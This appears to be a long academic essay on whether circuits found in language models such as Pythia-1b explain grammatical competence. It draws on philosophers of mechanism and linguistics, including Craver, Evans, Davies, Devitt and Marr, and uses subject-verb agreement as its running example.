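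The agreement circuit supports the weaker claim. It still worked with added adjectives and opening phrases, which showed that it was general but revealed nothing about its internal divisions. Its failure after "often" was more informative because it suggested that the last group of neurons works only right after a noun phrase. If so, the model carries the grammatical number and chooses the verb in separable operations. Yao and colleagues describe how to check this by keeping the earlier parts of the circuit fixed and searching for the neurons that choose the verb after an adverb.

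Other failures are not evidence about organisation, so Ylikoski's "might be" is the better wording. A search that ablates one head at a time may find no important head because two heads can each do the job alone. That failure comes from the method, and someone who took it as evidence about organisation would wrongly conclude that the behaviour has no location.

Complex localisation requires that researchers can study each part separately and make sense of what it does, which is less than critics often suppose. Ylikoski points out that the parts need not be next to each other, work in a linear sequence or serve only one function. Amplifying the filler-gap heads in Pythia-1b also improved the model's judgements of islands and quantifiers, but that alone does not count against localisation.

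If localisation keeps failing, researchers may need to redescribe the phenomenon itself. As an example, Ylikoski cites Cummins and two colleagues, who suggested that "the visual system" might be a collection of independent systems, most of which have nothing to do with building a conscious picture of the world. Negative polarity items, words such as "any", could be a similar case, since Kumon and Yanaka found no common mechanism across the contexts that allow them. They may have overlooked one, or what linguists treat as one ability may be several in these models.

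### Knowing where and when

van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists often announce a mechanism when they have found only its surroundings. He places the search for where and when something happens in a stage before mechanism. Suppose that four brain regions respond in turn to a sentence's sounds, words, syntax and meaning, that stimulating each region disrupts only its own kind of processing, and that recordings establish the order in which they act. For van Bree this is still a causal pathway. It shows how information flows between the regions but not how the cells in any region work out the syntax.

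His stages correspond quite closely to the methods used on language models:

| Stage | What researchers establish | Example from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correlates | Which activity accompanies the ability | A probe recovers the subject's number from the vector at the last word |
| Causal boundary | Which parts the ability depends on | Patching L13 H7 changes the preferred verb |
| Causal pathway | How information passes between the parts | Neurons at the subject affect the verb through L13 H7 |
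| Mechanism | How the parts interact to compute the result | The steps by which particular inputs make a neuron favour "are" |

To decide whether an account has reached the last stage, van Bree asks whether someone could predict what the system will do next from the state of its parts and a set of rules. Our account of computer memory passes this test because we know that memory stores binary symbols at addresses and how electrical signals switch the transistors that hold them. The parts used in the prediction must also help produce the system's behavior. Someone can predict a car's speed very accurately from the pointer on its speedometer, but if they knew only about the pointer, they would not understand how the car moves.

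By this test, a highly accurate probe may explain no more about grammatical competence than a speedometer explains about how a car moves. A successful patch is better evidence because it shows that the part affects the model's output. But a patch copies a signal from one run of the model to another, so researchers can do this without knowing how the model produced the signal or how later parts use it.

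### The agreement circuit against these standards

The circuit comes closest to a mechanistic explanation in identifying its parts. It contains ten neurons at the subject, attention head L13 H7, and eight neurons at the last word, all of which anyone can find and alter in a public model. Craver's standard also requires leaving out irrelevant parts, and Yao and colleagues checked several possible additions. Removing what the attention heads at the subject take from the subject itself lowered the agreement gap only from 3.48 to 3.43. The heads that carry number took almost nothing from either occurrence of "the". The list is still incomplete, as Yao and colleagues say, because L15 H2 and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal.

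The next standard concerns operations, where the names researchers give to parts can hide gaps in the explanation. "Amplifier", the name for the ten neurons at the subject, has some definite content, although it sounds like one of Craver's filler words. A neuron amplifies the plural signal if the vector it adds to the residual stream points in the direction that represents number in the next layer. Yao and colleagues used this alignment to pick some of their candidates. They also found that the direction seems to change from layer to layer, as MLP blocks add further information about number. The neurons at the subject therefore do more than strengthen a fixed signal, but it is unclear what else they do.

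The eight neurons at the last word raise a different puzzle. The neurons at the subject are active for plurals and almost silent for singulars. Yet neuron 4146 in layer 14, which promotes singular verbs, has an average activation of 1.67 after singular subjects and −0.05 after plural ones. Something turns the absence of a plural signal into active support for "is". One neuron could do this by itself. Let s be the strength of the plural signal, 0 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and suppose that the neuron computes

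activation = GELU(b − w · s)

where b and w are fixed by training. GELU, the function that Pythia's neurons apply to their input, leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. With b = 1.75 and w = 3.75, the activation is GELU(1.75) = 1.68 for a singular subject and GELU(−2) = −0.05 for a plural one, almost exactly the observed averages.

The match proves very little, because b and w were chosen to produce it. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation because it describes how the system could work, whereas a how-actually explanation describes how it does work. A researcher would get the second kind here by reading the neuron's real weights and checking whether L13 H7 supplies its input in this form. This would be extraordinarily difficult in a brain, but every weight is available in an open model.

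L13 H7 moves grammatical number from the subject to the last word. The architecture specifies how a head moves information, but not why this head moves the number of the right noun. In "The guard near the doctors", the model must use "guard" and ignore "doctors". If the ten neurons detect plural nouns in general, they should also activate at "doctors", and something has to stop that activity from producing a plural verb.

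The experiments do not show how the model selects the subject from among the nouns, and they were not designed to. Patching only what L13 H7 takes from the second noun had almost no effect, with a sufficiency of 0.016. This does not establish that the head is unaffected by "doctors", because both sentences in a pair contain the same second noun. Swapping activations at that noun therefore could not have revealed whether its number influences the head.

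*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* gives a more detailed division. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70m and found features that they label "plural noun", "plural matrix subject" (the plural subject of the main clause) and "generate a plural verb". Removing such features from plural subjects made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to singular subjects made it produce plural ones. The corresponding singular features worked less well. Similar experiments on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b gave similar results. If the labels are right, the model picks out the subject in the step from "plural noun" to "plural matrix subject", so this is the step left to explain. Explaining it would still require showing what distinguishes a subject from other plural nouns and how the model uses that difference.

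The remaining standard is organisation. The order of the main stages is clear, because information passes from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier words to later ones, but the organisation within each stage is less clear. Yao and colleagues traced routes between neurons and attention heads, but their tests do not show how the ten neurons at the subject affect one another. The neuron in layer 1 may start a chain in which each later neuron responds to the ones before it, or all ten may respond separately to a signal already in the residual stream. Ablating all ten would have the same effect on the verb in either case. Measuring the later neurons while ablating the earlier ones would distinguish the two possibilities.

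Across the ten versions of Pythia-410m, the leading agreement head at the end of training was on average 83 per cent of the way up the model, and it is at a similar height in Pythia-1b. Nobody has explained this regularity. It is the kind of fact about where and when something happens that van Bree places before mechanism. It may be a useful clue, since a head needs earlier layers to prepare the signal and later ones to act on it.

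Whether finding a circuit amounts to a mechanistic explanation depends on the phenomenon. The circuit comes fairly close to a full mechanism for how the model carries a noun's number to the verb along one route. As an account of subject-verb agreement as a whole, it is a sketch, because "subject" is a placeholder for the unexplained process by which the model identifies the subject.

### Can the system be taken apart?

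All this assumes that researchers can understand a system by studying its parts one at a time. Herbert Simon called systems that allow this nearly decomposable. Bechtel relays Simon's example of a building whose rooms are well but not perfectly insulated from one another. In the short run, each room settles to its own temperature almost independently. In the long run, heat passes between rooms, but one can predict its flow from each room's average temperature alone.

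Simon expected complex systems to be made of separable units, and illustrated why with two watchmakers who each build watches of 1,000 pieces. One has to start over whenever someone interrupts him, while the other builds stable units of about ten pieces and then combines them. With a 1 per cent chance of interruption at each step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000, while the chance of completing ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. If evolution works like watchmaking, systems built from separable units should be much more common.

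Bechtel doubts that evolution usually works this way. More often, a fairly uniform part of an organism grows and then its regions specialise, so they remain closely connected. Training a network looks more like this than like assembling a watch. Early in Pythia-1b's training, agreement depended on hundreds of neurons at the subject, and later it depended on a few dozen. Parts that form by specialisation may still be worth studying separately, but we have less reason to expect clean boundaries between them.

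Holists think that some systems cannot be usefully taken apart. Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero argue that mechanistic explanation depends on decomposition and localisation, and that parts of neuroscience now explain things without either. They say the explanation in those cases comes from the structure of the whole network and how its activity changes over time. In a simpler example from Charles Rathkopf, the share of shortest routes that pass through a junction can explain its traffic, but nothing about the junction by itself would.

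Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, replies that the holists' argument works only against a demanding kind of decomposition, which he calls atomism. An atomist describes what each part does with as little reference as possible to the rest of the system, and explains the whole from these descriptions. Changes elsewhere may stop a part from working, but they must not change which function it performs. Burnston agrees that complex systems violate this requirement. He instead proposes contextualism, which allows a part's function to vary with its surroundings and with the parts it interacts with. On this view, researchers can decompose the system separately for each context, so the failure of context-free descriptions does not show that decomposition fails.

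For agreement, the evidence goes against the holists. One attention head and 18 neurons carry most of the effect, while replacing the activity of more than 100,000 other neurons on the same route hardly changes it. In an early form of holism, the twentieth-century psychologist Karl Lashley held that in large areas of the brain, damage to memory depends on how much tissue is lost and not on which tissue. If models handled agreement like this, only the number of neurons a researcher removed would matter.

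Some of the parts also seem to act independently. Individually ablating each of the five neurons that weaken agreement raised the agreement gap by between 2.7 and 7.0 per cent. If the effects add up, ablating all five together should raise it by between 17.8 per cent (if four are at the bottom of the range) and 30.7 per cent (if four are at the top). The measured increase was 24.7 per cent, as one would expect from a nearly decomposable system, though the range is wide enough to allow moderate interactions.

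Holists can find better evidence in other work on syntax. Hanna and Mueller needed many hundreds of features to account for Pythia-70m's behaviour on garden-path sentences, too many for anyone to label by hand. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle found that different combinations of components may each be enough for the same task. Neither result proves that decomposition is impossible, but Simon himself warned that we might be unable to understand a complex system that does not divide into parts and subparts. A list of a thousand interacting features comes close to describing such a system.

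Choosing between atomism and contextualism is harder. The failure after "often" may not be a change of function, though it looks like one. Patching the circuit in those sentences still moves the verb in the expected direction, only by less, so its parts may be doing the same job while other parts do more. The neurons at the subject also seem to support atomism, since they responded to plurals and little else across 447 pairs of nouns and 144 other words. However, Yao and colleagues measured these responses only with each word directly after "The" at the start of a text, so the results don't show whether the neurons respond the same way in other contexts.

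Showing that the filler-gap heads matter both in filler-gap sentences and in sentences with quantifiers does not settle whether the atomist or the contextualist is right. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that these heads track hierarchical structure in general, which would give them one function in many constructions, as the atomist hopes. If they instead carry different information in the two kinds of sentence, the contextualist is right.

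Contextualism is the safer position at present because it claims less, but this also makes it harder to refute. A researcher who can redescribe a part for every context can explain away any failure by positing a new context. Burnston's proposal avoids this problem only if researchers can say in advance what makes two contexts different. The suggestion that some neurons work only immediately after a noun phrase meets this condition, since anyone can test it on new sentences.

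### What counts as explaining a network

Two recent papers apply this philosophy to interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the explanations it seeks, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the network that assigns probabilities to the next word, not the larger product built around it, which may also search the web or combine several models. An ontic explanation refers to things that are really in the network, rather than offering a convenient rule of thumb. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from beginning to end without gaps, and a falsifiable one could be shown to be wrong.

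The agreement circuit meets three of these conditions well enough. It concerns the model's own probabilities, its neurons and heads exist, and the test with adverbs could have supported it but did not. It fails the requirement of an unbroken chain, because it begins after the model has registered the noun's number and leaves out how the model selects the subject. Read strictly, this requirement would exclude almost every circuit found for grammar. Craver's scale from sketch to full mechanism is more useful, because it lets us credit the links that researchers have established while still noting the gaps.

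Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat explanatory faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the activations sᵢ it predicts at every layer i match the model's real activations xᵢ. This is stricter than the faithfulness scores used for circuits, which check only the output. An explanation might predict "are" for all the right sentences and still be wrong about the activations at every intermediate layer.

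The measure is hard to apply to a single ability. In Pythia-1b, xᵢ has 2,048 components at each position, and they hold information about the last word, the topic and much else besides grammatical number. An account of agreement should not have to predict all of that. One could compare only the part of xᵢ that matters for agreement, but picking out that part already requires a decomposition of the activations.

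Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a model has a single correct decomposition. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model get different sets of features, as one broad feature splits into several narrow ones. Many see this as a problem because they assume the model has one true set. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. Each part of a mechanism may contain a smaller mechanism, and which level to study depends on what one wants to explain or control.

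Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that every network has a unique underlying explanation, which researchers try to recover. But they also accept that the best explanation to give depends on its purpose and on how much precision the user needs, which narrows the disagreement. The results on grammatical agreement fit this middle ground. "L13 H7 carries the number" and "one direction within L13 H7 carries the number" describe the same process at different levels of detail, so nobody has to choose between them. This pluralism about levels does not extend to two accounts that predict different results for the same intervention, since at most one of them can be right.

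Williams and colleagues also object to contrasting mechanisms with behaviour. Behaviour shows what needs explaining, and unusual errors can suggest what kind of mechanism to look for. For example, Pythia-1b's remaining agreement errors involve attractors, so the second noun sometimes affects the verb. If the model marks plurals with a signal and singulars only by its absence, it should make more errors on "The key to the cabinets" than on "The keys to the cabinet", because a singular second noun has no signal to add. Counting errors on the two kinds of sentence would test this without examining the model's internals.

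## Can a component embody a rule of grammar?

Two grammars can contain different rules and still generate the same sentences. One grammar of English might have a single rule that a verb takes the number of its subject. Another might have a separate rule for each construction. For example, after a prepositional phrase the verb agrees with the noun before the preposition, and after a relative clause it agrees with the noun before "that". With enough of these special rules, the two grammars would generate the same sentences. Anyone who claims that Pythia-1b has learned the general rule has to explain why the model has that rule and not the collection of special ones.

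### Rules that fit and rules that guide

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), W. V. Quine distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour guided by one. Behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule describes it accurately. A rule guides behaviour only if it helps to cause it, and Quine thought this required the person to know the rule and be able to state it. Danish schoolboys who have memorised the rules of English can be guided by them. Native speakers mostly cannot state the rules, so by this standard their speech merely fits them, and it can fit other sets of rules equally well. Chomsky needed rules that guide people who cannot state them. Quine challenged linguists to say what evidence could show that a speaker has one such set of rules rather than another that fits just as well.

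Chomsky replied to Quine that data never single out one theory in any science, and that linguistics is no worse off than physics. Most philosophers think this answered Quine, but King argues in *Quine and Chomsky* that it did not.

The ability to state a rule is a poor test for a language model. Many models can state the agreement rule, but this may have nothing to do with how they produce "are" rather than "is". A better answer to Quine would use evidence about what goes on inside the speaker or the model.

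### A language of 100 sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed an answer of this kind in 1981. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out the example on which it rests. A small language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on), and every sentence joins one name to one predicate. If "a" names John and "F" applies to bald people, then "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. The language has 10 × 10 = 100 sentences, and at least three theories give all of them the right meanings:

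| Theory | Axioms | Number |
|---|---|---|
| List | One for each sentence | 100 |
| Compositional | One for each name, one for each predicate, and one for how they combine | 21 |
| Predicate-based | One for each name, and one for each predicate that also covers how it combines with names | 20 |

Evans proposed that to know one of these theories tacitly is to have a particular set of dispositions. A speaker tacitly knows that "a" names John if, for every predicate Φ, the following holds:

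If the speaker tacitly knows that Φ applies to whatever is Ψ, and hears "Φa", the speaker judges that the utterance is true if and only if John is Ψ.

Evans used "disposition" to mean a real state of the speaker that causes these judgements, not just a regularity in them. A speaker with the list has 100 such states, one for each sentence. A speaker with the compositional theory has 20. Two of them work together whenever the speaker understands a sentence, and each contributes to understanding ten sentences.

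This difference should show in how speakers learn and forget sentences. Ten well-chosen sentences are enough to use every name and every predicate once. A speaker with the compositional theory could learn the words from those ten and then understand the other 90, while a speaker with the list would have to learn the 90 one by one. If the first speaker lost the state for "a", they would lose ten sentences, and if they lost the states for both "a" and "F", they would lose 19. If the second speaker lost one entry from the list, they would lose one sentence.

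Evans did not think that tacit knowledge was a kind of belief. Wright illustrates the reason with a rat that avoids a poisonous food. A person who believes that the food is poisonous can act on the belief in many ways, such as keeping the food from her children or giving it to an enemy. The rat only avoids it, so attributing a belief to the rat adds nothing to saying that the food once made it ill and it is now disposed to avoid it. Similarly, tacit knowledge of an axiom helps a speaker understand and produce sentences, but it does not combine with the speaker's beliefs or serve other purposes. *Knowledge of grammar as a propositional attitude* (2000) disputes this, defending Chomsky's view that we know grammatical principles in much the same way as we know ordinary facts.

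Evans's description fits the grammatical features that Hanna and Mueller found. In Gemma-2-2b, features for subjects and objects affected which word the model predicted next but had little effect on its answers to questions about who did what. If these features amount to tacit knowledge, it is knowledge for predicting words. This use is narrower than Evans expected, since answering such questions is also a use of language.

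Wright accepts that evidence from learning and loss matters but denies that it favours the compositional theory. Someone could keep the list of sentence meanings and add a causal claim, for instance that one brain state contributes to understanding every sentence with "a" in it. The expanded list would predict the same losses without any axiom about what "a" means. Wright also asks why Evans needs only 20 states for a theory with 21 axioms. No state corresponds to the axiom for combining names with predicates, yet the theory is useless without it.

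According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), the philosopher Alexander Miller has replied that any theory tested by whether it yields the right meanings is a theory of meaning. Part of Wright's complaint is that the causal evidence may show sensitivity to syntax and not to meaning. This is not a problem for grammar, because sensitivity to syntax is what a grammatical rule requires. The missing axiom is a bigger problem, because a rule of grammar is much more like the axiom for combining words than like an axiom for a single name. Someone may find the states that mark "keys" and "doctors" as plural without finding anything that corresponds to the rule of agreement.

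### Davies's test

Martin Davies turned Evans's proposal into a general test. When a system's responses to many inputs share a pattern, Davies asks whether the system contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of them. If it does, the system has the rule that describes the pattern. If each response has a separate cause, the system merely conforms to the rule.

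Davies also showed how a common cause can mislead. In his example, a speaker has memorised the list of 100 meanings and keeps them in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. Nutrients reach the cells along the rows and columns. If the supply to the row for "a" fails, the speaker forgets the meanings of all ten sentences about John, as if he had lost the meaning of one word. But he never had a separate piece of knowledge about "a", only ten memorised meanings in cells that shared a supply. For Davies, the supply does not count as tacit knowledge because it works the same way whatever information the cells hold.

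Ablating part of a language model can impair several grammatical abilities at once even if they share no rule. For example, if a researcher zeroes a few neurons with very large activations, the model may get worse at subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns and determiners only because all three depend on those neurons to keep later activations within a normal range.

Davies therefore looked at revision as well as loss. If speakers start using "a" as a name for Mary, someone with the compositional theory should need only one correction to reinterpret all ten sentences that contain it, whereas someone with the list would have to revise ten entries. Revision can also distinguish the two shorter theories, which differ by only one axiom. If speakers began to use every sentence to deny what it used to assert, so that "Fa" meant that John is not bald, the compositional theory would need one change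 and the predicate-based theory would need ten.

### Can a neural network pass?

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. She places it between explicit knowledge, where a system stores a rule and looks it up, and mere conformity. Davies set three conditions for it:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
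- Causal systematicity: one common factor produces all the responses that share a pattern.
- Syntactic structure: the inputs that need the same treatment share a property that makes the common factor respond to them.

("Syntactic" here refers to a property of the input with causal effects, not to grammar.)

Davies denied that networks with distributed representations could meet the condition of syntactic structure. Such a network represents a word as a pattern of activity over many units, and the pattern varies with context. The pattern for "coffee" may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have nothing exactly in common, nothing guarantees that the same part of the network will respond to both, and the network also fails the condition of causal systematicity.

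*Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a similar view among connectionists, the researchers who model the mind with neural networks. On their standard account, which came from Paul Smolensky, a theory of competence describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour, but knowing the theory is not what causes that behaviour. The article contrasts this with a "rogue" account, on which one system, or one aspect of a system, embodies the theory and another does not. The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied seems to fit the rogue account better, because two of its units hold the subject's number until the verb arrives, while ten others track the number of the most recent noun.

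Budding replies to Davies by weakening his condition. She requires only that the representations of similar inputs lie close together in the model's vector space, so that the model tends to process them in the same way. They need not share an identical property. The coffee example is already less of a problem for transformers, because each token starts with the same vector wherever it occurs and only later layers adapt it to its context.

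However, closeness is the wrong property for grammar. Suppose a model represents "keys" as (5, 1), "key" as (5, −1) and "doctors" as (−5, 1), where the first coordinate reflects the word's meaning and the second its grammatical number. "Keys" is only 2 units from "key" and 10 from "doctors", yet it takes the same verb form as "doctors". A later component can treat the two plurals alike if it responds only to the second coordinate, which is 1 for both and −1 for "key".

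Plural nouns in Pythia-1b do share something like this, so agreement may nearly meet the original condition. Davies's worry about context is weaker here, because activations from sentences with prepositional phrases can control the verb in sentences with relative clauses. The plural signal must therefore be similar enough in both contexts for the same later components to use it.

Budding's evidence for causal systematicity comes from edits to facts in GPT-J. When researchers changed the model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it usually gave the new answer to paraphrases of the prompt too, and most unrelated facts stayed the same. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the change should have affected only one of them. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits fail to spread and others spread too far, and she accepts that an edit may work in a layer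 that does not store the fact. A single layer may also contain only part of the common factor. She considers the evidence that models represent grammatical rules fairly robust, but her argument is about facts, so the case for grammar has to come from experiments on grammar.

### Agreement, fillers and "any"

The experiments on subject-verb agreement are enough to reject the equivalent of Evans's list. The circuit in Pythia-1b works with nouns and verbs the researchers did not use to find it, so it does not consist of a separate link for each pair of words. The transfer between constructions is also evidence against a separate rule for each one. The nutrient problem is less serious for patching than for ablation, because a patch carries specific information. Patching from a singular sentence makes the model favour a singular verb, whereas a failure in some general supply would only make the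 choice of verb less reliable.

It is less clear whether one rule covers agreement between subject and verb, determiner and noun, and pronoun and antecedent. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that the three types share units, as one would expect from a common factor. But Davies's test is whether those units produce the responses in all three types. To find out, a researcher would have to alter the units for one type and measure the effect on the other two.

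Filler-gap constructions come closer to passing. Kumon and Yanaka used patching to find three heads in Pythia-1b that carry information about the filler in all seven constructions they examined. The evidence from learning is mixed. If the model acquired one rule for all seven, Evans would expect it to master them together, but the mechanism became effective for embedded questions well before it did for pseudo-clefts. This need not mean that the rules are separate, because a model might have one way to carry a filler to its gap and still have to learn how to recognise a filler in each construction, which would take longer for rarer constructions.

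By contrast, Kumon and Yanaka found that for negative polarity items, different parts of the model mattered most depending on whether the word that permits "any" was "no", "if" or a superlative. A model with one rule for all these contexts, such as a check for downward entailment, should have a common factor that responds in all of them. The apparent lack of one is evidence against such a rule in the model. But linguists disagree about whether a single condition covers every context, so a correct grammar of English might contain a separate rule for each type.

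None of this singles out one grammar, because several circuits can fit the same evidence. But Davies's test is still a partial answer to Quine, because it rules out some grammars that fit all the sentences.

### Teaching a model a new rule

Revision would be a more demanding test of a common rule than patching, and researchers can carry it out by continuing a model's training. They could train Pythia-1b to reverse agreement, so that "The guards near the doctor" takes "is" and "The guard near the doctors" takes "are". The new training text would use only prepositional phrases and a limited set of nouns and verbs. It would contain as many singular subjects as plural ones, so that the model could not succeed by preferring one verb everywhere. The researchers would then test the model on other words and other constructions:

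| What the model had learned | New words after a prepositional phrase | Relative clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate links between words | Normal agreement | Normal agreement |
| A rule for each construction | Reversed | Normal agreement |
| One general rule | Reversed | Reversed |

This design distinguishes revising the model's rule from damaging the model. If the extra training merely disrupted the model, its accuracy on relative clauses, scored by ordinary English grammar, would fall towards 50 per cent, the level of guessing. If the new rule spread to relative clauses, accuracy would fall towards zero, because the model would consistently choose the wrong verb.

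But revision could mislead in the same way as loss. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises the possibility of another nutrient story, in which a shared cause revises many sentences together without containing a rule. This could easily happen in a language model. Training might swap the effects of the last few neurons, so that those that had promoted plural verbs promoted singular ones, and vice versa. Agreement would then reverse in every construction that uses those neurons, even if the model identified the subject by a separate rule in each.

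Researchers could check for this by retraining only one suspected part, such as head 7 in layer 13, and then repeating the experiment with other heads. If retraining any head reversed agreement equally well, the result would be little evidence that head 7 has a special role, just as a successful edit is little evidence of where a model stores a fact. If only a few heads worked, and the reversal spread from each of them to every construction, that would be strong evidence that those heads contribute to a common rule.

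A failure to spread would be harder to interpret, because the model might keep its general rule and learn an exception for prepositional phrases, as people do when they learn an irregular verb. A researcher could test for this by checking whether the old circuit still carried the subject's number in the retrained sentences and a later component reversed its effect.

The same approach would work for negative polarity items. After training a model to avoid "any" in sentences with "no", researchers could test whether it also avoided "any" after "if". Kumon and Yanaka's results suggest that it would not.

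### Structure rules and processing rules

Even a model that passed all these tests might not represent a rule of grammar. Michael Devitt, in *Ignorance of Language* (2006), distinguishes structure rules, which describe the sentences that speakers produce, from processing rules, which govern how speakers produce them. The processing rules must respect the structure rules by yielding sentences with the right structure, but they need not include the structure rules themselves. A pocket calculator, for example, respects the law that the order of addition does not matter, since it gives the same answer to 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, but no step in its working applies that law.

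Devitt calls the thesis that people represent linguistic rules in their minds "implausible and unsupported". King sees Devitt's view as a way to accept Quine's criticisms without giving up generative grammar, since linguists can keep their rules as descriptions of the language while psychologists find out how speakers process it.

Slezak, in *Linguistic Explanation and 'Psychological Reality'*, replies that Devitt attacks a view Chomsky does not hold. Devitt takes "represent" in the sense in which a picture represents a scene, which Chomsky explicitly rejected. Slezak compares Chomsky's theory to Descartes's account of how we see distance with two eyes. Descartes wrote that this simple act implicitly contains reasoning like that of a surveyor who works out an object's distance by sighting it from two places. A geometrical theory can describe this computation even though the person knows no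 geometry. Devitt says that he takes no firm stand on what Chomsky meant and wants to evaluate the possible views regardless of who holds them.

The dispute over Chomsky makes little difference to language models, because Davies's test doesn't require any part of a model to represent the rule as a sentence or picture does. A model would do more than conform to the rule if a common factor produced agreement in every construction.

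Devitt's distinction still helps identify which rule a component embodies. The circuit in Pythia-1b appears to follow a processing rule, which is to carry the number marked at the subject to the last word and promote the verb forms that match. In most of the sentences that Yao and colleagues tested, this conforms to the structure rule that verbs agree with their subjects. After "often", however, the model's verbs still follow the structure rule, but the circuit accounts for less than half of the effect. The structure rule therefore covers more sentences than the circuit's processing rule, so it would be a mistake to say that the circuit embodies the structure rule.

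Devitt remarks that the matter would be settled if we could look into the brain and see whether it contained representations, as we can look in a book. Researchers can look at every weight and activation in an open model, but this has not settled the matter, because weights have no labels and researchers have to work out what they do from their effects.

### Do noun phrases line up with neurons?

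David Poeppel and David Embick raised a more general difficulty in *Defining the Relation Between Linguistics and Neuroscience* (2005), which is that nobody knows how to match the units and operations of linguistics with those of neuroscience. Linguists describe language with units such as morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), noun phrases and clauses, and operations such as joining two phrases into a larger one. Neuroscientists describe the brain with units such as neurons and columns of cortex, and operations such as strengthening a synapse. The two fields also work at different levels of detail. A linguist may distinguish many operations within syntax, while a researcher running a brain-imaging study looks for where "syntax" as a whole takes place.

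They propose to connect the two fields through computation. Linguists would break the operations in their theories into simpler ones that groups of neurons could plausibly carry out, and neuroscientists would look for those simpler operations. Under this proposal, it is premature to search for the place in the brain that handles noun phrases.

Part of this problem disappears in a language model. A biologist who has described a neuron's chemistry still has to find out what the neuron computes, whereas the equations for an attention head or an artificial neuron specify the computation exactly. The mismatch in the level of detail remains, because researchers who select the 1 per cent of units that best separate acceptable from unacceptable sentences are asking a question about as coarse as the one in brain imaging. Someone also still has to show that a certain set of sums and products carries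 out a grammatical operation, since an artificial neuron's equation has no terms for subjects or clauses.

Researchers have partly broken agreement down into operations simple enough for neurons or attention heads to perform, as Poeppel and Embick recommend. These operations are registering a grammatical number, moving it and selecting a verb form. Nobody has yet broken down the identification of the subject in the same way.

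A model may have rules even without a neat match between them and its components. Wright, in his alternative to Evans's account, compares a theory of meaning to a programme that would explain how a pigeon finds its way home. A bird could embody such a programme even if its brain had no separate state for each line. Similarly, Davies's common factor could be a direction spread over thousands of neurons, or a circuit of several heads and neurons. In either case, the model as a whole would embody the rule, but no single head or neuron would.

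## Does a mechanism behind a model's outputs explain its competence?

A linguist could accept that some group of heads and neurons in Pythia-1b embodies a rule of agreement, and still object that finding it explains the model's performance rather than its competence. Researchers find circuits by tracing how a model produces particular outputs, which are performance. Competence, on either reading, extends to sentences that nobody has written or tested.

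### What a system computes, and why

This objection usually draws on a distinction that the neuroscientist David Marr made in *Vision* (1982). Marr held that we fully understand an information-processing system only when we can describe it at three levels, and he used a cash register to illustrate them:

| Level | What we want to know | Cash register | Agreement in Pythia-1b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What the system computes, and why | Addition, because of what a bill has to be | The verb form that matches the subject |
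| Algorithmic | How it represents things, and the steps it takes | Decimal digits, added from the right with carrying | Mark a plural subject, carry the signal to the last word, promote matching verbs |
| Implementational | What carries out the steps | Gears or electronics | Particular neurons and attention heads |

The reason a cash register should add is easy to overlook. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order in which a customer buys things shouldn't change the bill. Marr observed that requirements like these single out addition as what a cash register ought to compute, but nobody could discover them by looking at the register's gears.

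Someone who traced every gear of a mechanical calculator through 400 sums would know how it produced those 400 totals, but might still wonder whether it adds or does something that matches addition only for small numbers. The agreement circuit leaves a similar doubt, because Yao and colleagues could test it on only a limited set of sentences. The rule that verbs agree with their subjects covers infinitely many sentences, since a speaker can always put another phrase or clause between subject and verb. A list of neurons and heads doesn't show whether the model follows that rule or another that gives the same verbs in the tested sentences. To state the rule, a researcher needs the notion of a subject, which comes from a theory of grammar. Marr likewise compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone.

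This is a good argument against relying on circuits alone. But Marr wanted all three levels, and studies of agreement already take the top one from linguistics, because anyone who writes a minimal pair has assumed what the model ought to compute. Linguistics does not explain why a language model computes it. Training rewarded the model only for predicting text, and a verb that agrees with its subject is usually more likely than one that does not, so the model may compute agreement in order to predict text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against concluding that predicting words is therefore all that a model does, since a training objective does not fully describe what the trained system does.

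### The case from linguistics

Some linguists who reject language models as theories of competence still accept the search for mechanisms. In a set of slides, Katzir (2026) treats part of competence as a computer program and says linguists try to work out both the program and the computer that runs it, including its programming language, learning algorithm and processing mechanisms. On this view, an attention head that carries "plural" to the verb might belong to the program or only to the processing, and a successful patch doesn't show which.

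Katzir's main complaint is that language models lack two distinctions that people have. One is between competence and performance. Readers tend to get lost in "The nurse the boy the teacher scolded hugged smiled", which has one clause inside another inside a third. With time and a pencil, they can work out that the teacher scolded the boy, the boy hugged the nurse and the nurse smiled. Their grammar therefore covers the sentence, and only their memory failed. Katzir argues that a language model has no such gap between competence and performance, so if it misreads the sentence, its knowledge is at fault and more time won't help.

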